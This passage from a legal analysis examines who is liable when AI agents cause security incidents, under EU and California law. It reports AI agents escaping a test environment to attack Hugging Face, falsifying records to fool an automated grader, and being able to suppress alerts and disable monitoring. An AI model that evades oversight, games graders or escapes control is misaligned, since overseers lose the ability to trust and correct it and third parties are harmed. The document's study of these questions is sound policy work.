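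The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to systems that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses, which is much of what a triage agent does. They also limit the category to organisations that a member state has designated as critical. The payroll company's agent therefore falls outside the category on both grounds, unless a member state has designated the company.

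The word "solely" matters more at a power company. The Commission excludes from the category an AI system that monitors a grid's network for cyber threats, but includes one that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about load or shutdowns. An agent that does both would no longer be solely for cybersecurity.

An agent that can disconnect a water plant's control server is harder to classify. Its purpose may be purely defensive, but the Omnibus defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and disconnecting the wrong server might do that. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding either, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.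 A water company would be prudent to treat such an agent as high-risk.

Recital 55 excludes cybersecurity tools from only one high-risk category. Another covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. If the payroll company set its agent to score employees as possible insider threats, the agent could become high-risk. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, so the company could not leave those duties to its vendor.

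### Who owns the risk at a developer

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and these rules already apply. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on a very large scale, can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

The Code asks developers to assign four responsibilities:

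| Responsibility | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance that the arrangements work | Internal audit or a similar function, with outside assessors where appropriate |

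This closely resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends, with a board committee above them. It would give a regulator somebody to question about OpenAI's restart of 7 July. But the executives whom the Code makes responsible for responding to an incident also want the research to continue. The Code requires someone independent to monitor them, though it does not expressly give that person the power to refuse a restart.

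The Code also sets its own deadlines for reporting to the EU's AI Office. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both deadlines apply even if nobody was injured. If the five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had until about 25 July, five days after its staff connected the two events. It is less certain that the limit applied, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage and the Act's duties centre on models that companies put on the market.

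### Outsourced security under NIS2 and DORA

Two other EU laws, NIS2 and DORA, currently matter more for a company that outsources its security. NIS2 is a cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and digital services. DORA is a regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms.

Under Article 20 of NIS2, a company's management must approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must allow authorities to hold managers liable for infringements. According to the directive's preamble, these duties apply whether a company maintains its systems itself or outsources the work. At the most important organisations, authorities can seek to suspend the chief executive temporarily as a last resort. Managed security providers have their own duties under NIS2, but these do not replace the customer's.

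DORA is more explicit. Article 5 gives the management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk. Under Article 28, a financial firm that buys technology services stays fully responsible for its legal obligations. A bank therefore remains answerable to its supervisor when its provider uses an AI agent to close alerts. Its directors would need to know which alerts the agent may close and how often it is wrong.

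Under NIS2, a company must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Under DORA, a firm must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The EU's data-protection law allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

Agents make it harder to determine when a company becomes aware of a breach. In the payroll breach, the agent closed the alert as harmless, so it is hard to argue that the company knew of an attack at 2:14. European data-protection authorities count awareness from when an organisation is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and they expect it to have ways of finding out promptly. If the agent had correctly identified the intruder but left its report in a queue until nine, a regulator could reasonably count the deadline from 2:14, because otherwise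 a company could delay its deadline by not reading its agent's reports.

### California's AB 316 and SB 53

AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. This rules out, as a legal defence, what Nissenbaum described as blaming the computer.

Even under this law, the person suing still has to prove that the defendant is liable. In a negligence claim, that means showing that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another company. If the payroll company's customers sued, the company could not argue that the agent closed the alert by itself, but it could argue that it had tested the agent properly and that the miss was unforeseeable. The quality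 of its tests would then be central to the case.

SB 53, also in force since January, covers developers of the most compute-intensive models and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Unusually, it also covers models that a company uses only internally. These large developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

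Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers the theft or alteration of model weights, or a loss of control, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

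Another type of incident requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the July agents falsified records to fool an automated grader. California could argue that this fits the definition because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that crude attempts to fool a grader do not show materially greater catastrophic risk. The law needs a clearer trigger, such as the EU Code's reference to cyberattacks, because it leaves doubt about whether an attack by hundreds of agents on another company qualifies.

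Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects certain employees who report dangers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued over the July breach under older and broader laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later.

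California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an exploitable environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The state rejects the idea of rogue machines and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Showing this would help the state rebut the argument, which AB 316 still allows, that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

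The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted messages. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 cases publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The attorney general also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

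California is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If each misleading statement that reached a customer counts, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeal court counted misleading communications as violations when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

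Court orders may matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than any money it has to pay. A judge could require particular safeguards and punish the company for ignoring them, which would make some of its voluntary reforms compulsory. The state would first have to persuade the court that a risk to anyone with an internet connection is a public nuisance, even though the known intrusions affected particular organisations.

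OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. His point about other laboratories is fair as a comment on enforcement, but it is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring. Advocacy groups have in any case sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together under the same law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). As private parties, they must show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do.

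If the case survives the early motions, the state can also question OpenAI's employees under oath. A court might then learn why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Hugging Face is not a party and would have to bring its own claim for its losses.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law sets comparable duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

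Approval before release would not have stopped the July breach, because the research model behind most of it had not been released. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have learned about the message board if someone had told them. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would most directly help a victim such as Hugging Face, which might no longer have to prove carelessness.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. That could matter to the payroll company, whose contract caps what it can recover from its vendor.

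### Two security chiefs

California's complaint names no individual, but Florida named Sam Altman personally in a separate suit about ChatGPT (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Security executives often worry more about two earlier cases.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier Uber breach, and Sullivan had testified to the Commission ten days before he learned of the new one. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, and they signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. He did not tell the Commission about the new breach, and later gave Uber's new chief executive a misleading account of it.

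In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the company and of misprision, which means knowing of a serious federal crime and acting to conceal it. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, knew about the payment to the hackers, but prosecutors never charged him.

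The other case concerned SolarWinds. Russian hackers had secretly altered the company's network software to get into its customers' systems. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claim that poor cybersecurity breached the rules on internal accounting controls. He let the SEC proceed with its claim that a security statement on the company's website was misleading. Brown had allegedly promoted the statement while knowing of serious weaknesses in the company's password and access controls. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and can't bring them again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

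| | Sullivan | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Main accusation | Hid a known breach from a federal investigation | Misled investors about the state of security |
| State of mind in question | Knowledge and intent | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Outcome | Convicted; upheld on appeal | Mostly dismissed, then dropped |

Neither case makes it an offence to miss an attack. A head of security who honestly relied on an agent's "harmless" verdict would lack the knowledge needed to convict Sullivan, but that protection would end once they learned the truth. If an analyst reopened the payroll alert at nine and found the theft, and the head of security kept the agent's verdict in the file to avoid notifying anyone, the false verdict would serve much the same purpose as Uber's false agreements.

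The SolarWinds case matters more for what executives say in public. Suppose the payroll company's website promises that analysts investigate every alert, while an agent closes nine in ten without anyone reading them. An executive who approves that promise knowing how the agent works risks the kind of claim that survived dismissal in the case against Brown. The SEC's withdrawal doesn't remove this risk, because it settled no point of law and another regulator or a shareholder could bring a similar claim.

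Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or carefully selected experts. The rule is written as if every expert is a person, so it is unclear whether an AI agent qualifies. A board would be safer relying on a named officer who had tested the agent than on the agent's own report. The rule protects only directors, so a head of security who isn't on the board could not use it.

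### How long records must last

Legal minimums for keeping records vary widely:

| Rule | Records | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | A high-risk system's automatic logs | Six months, once the articles apply |
| New York's cybersecurity rule for financial firms | Audit trails for detecting and responding to attacks | Three years |
| EU Code of Practice | Documents about serious incidents | Five years |
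| American duty to preserve evidence | Anything relevant to an expected lawsuit | Until the dispute ends |

Six months is too short a retention period for most disputes. California's Unfair Competition Law allows claims for four years, so a company could lawfully delete an agent's logs long before anyone sued over what the agent did. The payroll company's log entries, estimated at a gigabyte a day, would total about 1.5 terabytes over four years, which is cheap to store.

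Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records, including those set to be deleted automatically. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion, including any use of other accounts or services. In American federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that never logged the information usually faces no such penalty, which gives a cynical company a reason to log less.

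### Several agents from several firms

Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog that current law assumes one agent with one developer and one user. If a coordinating agent chooses other firms' agents while it works, no person has chosen the combination. If harm then comes from how the agents interact, the victim faces a "near-impossible task" in showing which agent caused it.

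Suppose that in the payroll server outage, one firm ran the triage agent, a second ran the response agent and a third ran the cloud service, and the missed payday cost $300,000. Civil courts generally require proof that a defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. If the evidence shows only that one of the three firms was at fault, and each is equally likely, the probability for each is about 33%. The payroll company could therefore lose against all three, even though one of them was to blame.

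Now suppose that each handoff left a record, and the records show that the response agent relied on an outdated inventory. The payroll company can then bring a fairly ordinary claim against the second firm. A court could reduce the award if the payroll company had configured the token too broadly. If the court assigned the payroll company 20% of the fault, the company would recover $240,000, before any cap in the contract.

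Srinivasan overstates some of the legal obstacles. AB 316 denies the autonomy defence to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. All three companies she considers would therefore lose that defence, although she writes that the law does not specify which one does. Each could still blame the others. Employers can be liable for employees' acts that they never approved, or even forbade, if these fall within the scope of the job, although Srinivasan argues that they must have authorised the specific act. The scope-of-the-job rule does not apply directly to software, but courts could extend its logic to a company that gives an agent a job.

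Courts have also dealt with missing evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit his eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to show that he had not caused the injury. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court let him sue the doctors and nurses together and required them to explain what had happened while he was unconscious. *Ybarra* resembles an outage involving several firms' agents, because only the defendants could see what happened.

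These precedents have limits. In *Summers* both hunters had been careless, but perhaps only one firm was careless in the outage. Many courts outside California have hesitated to follow *Ybarra*. Negligence claims also often fail when the only loss is money, as with an unpaid wage bill. The payroll company would then have to rely on its contracts.

Contract law can make causation much simpler. If one provider promised that only web servers would go offline automatically, and it hired the other two firms, the payroll company needs to prove only that the provider broke its promise. The provider can then work out which of its suppliers to pursue. If the payroll company hired the three firms separately, it needs the handoff records to work out which firm was responsible.

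The EU has gone further for injured consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows they are likely. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

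A patient could use these rules if an agent wrongly disconnected a hospital system and caused an injury. Only individuals can claim, so the payroll company could not use them. Its customers' employees would also struggle to claim, since the directive covers the destruction or corruption of personal data but not its theft. The EU had planned a companion law with similar presumptions for claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

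Existing law can therefore handle many chains of agents if the records exist. Srinivasan's point is stronger where records are missing, and where every firm took reasonable care but the agents interacted badly. In the second case, perfect logs would show the cause but no negligence. The victim would need a contractual promise or strict liability, which doesn't depend on negligence.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff and a verifiable identity for each agent, and that legislators set rules for dividing liability. One of her options is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible. This would give victims an obvious defendant, but the developer may have had no say in which agents a customer connected or what permissions those agents had. A presumption against any firm that can't produce its own handoff records would put the burden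 on the companies that could have kept those records, and give them a reason to keep them before an incident.
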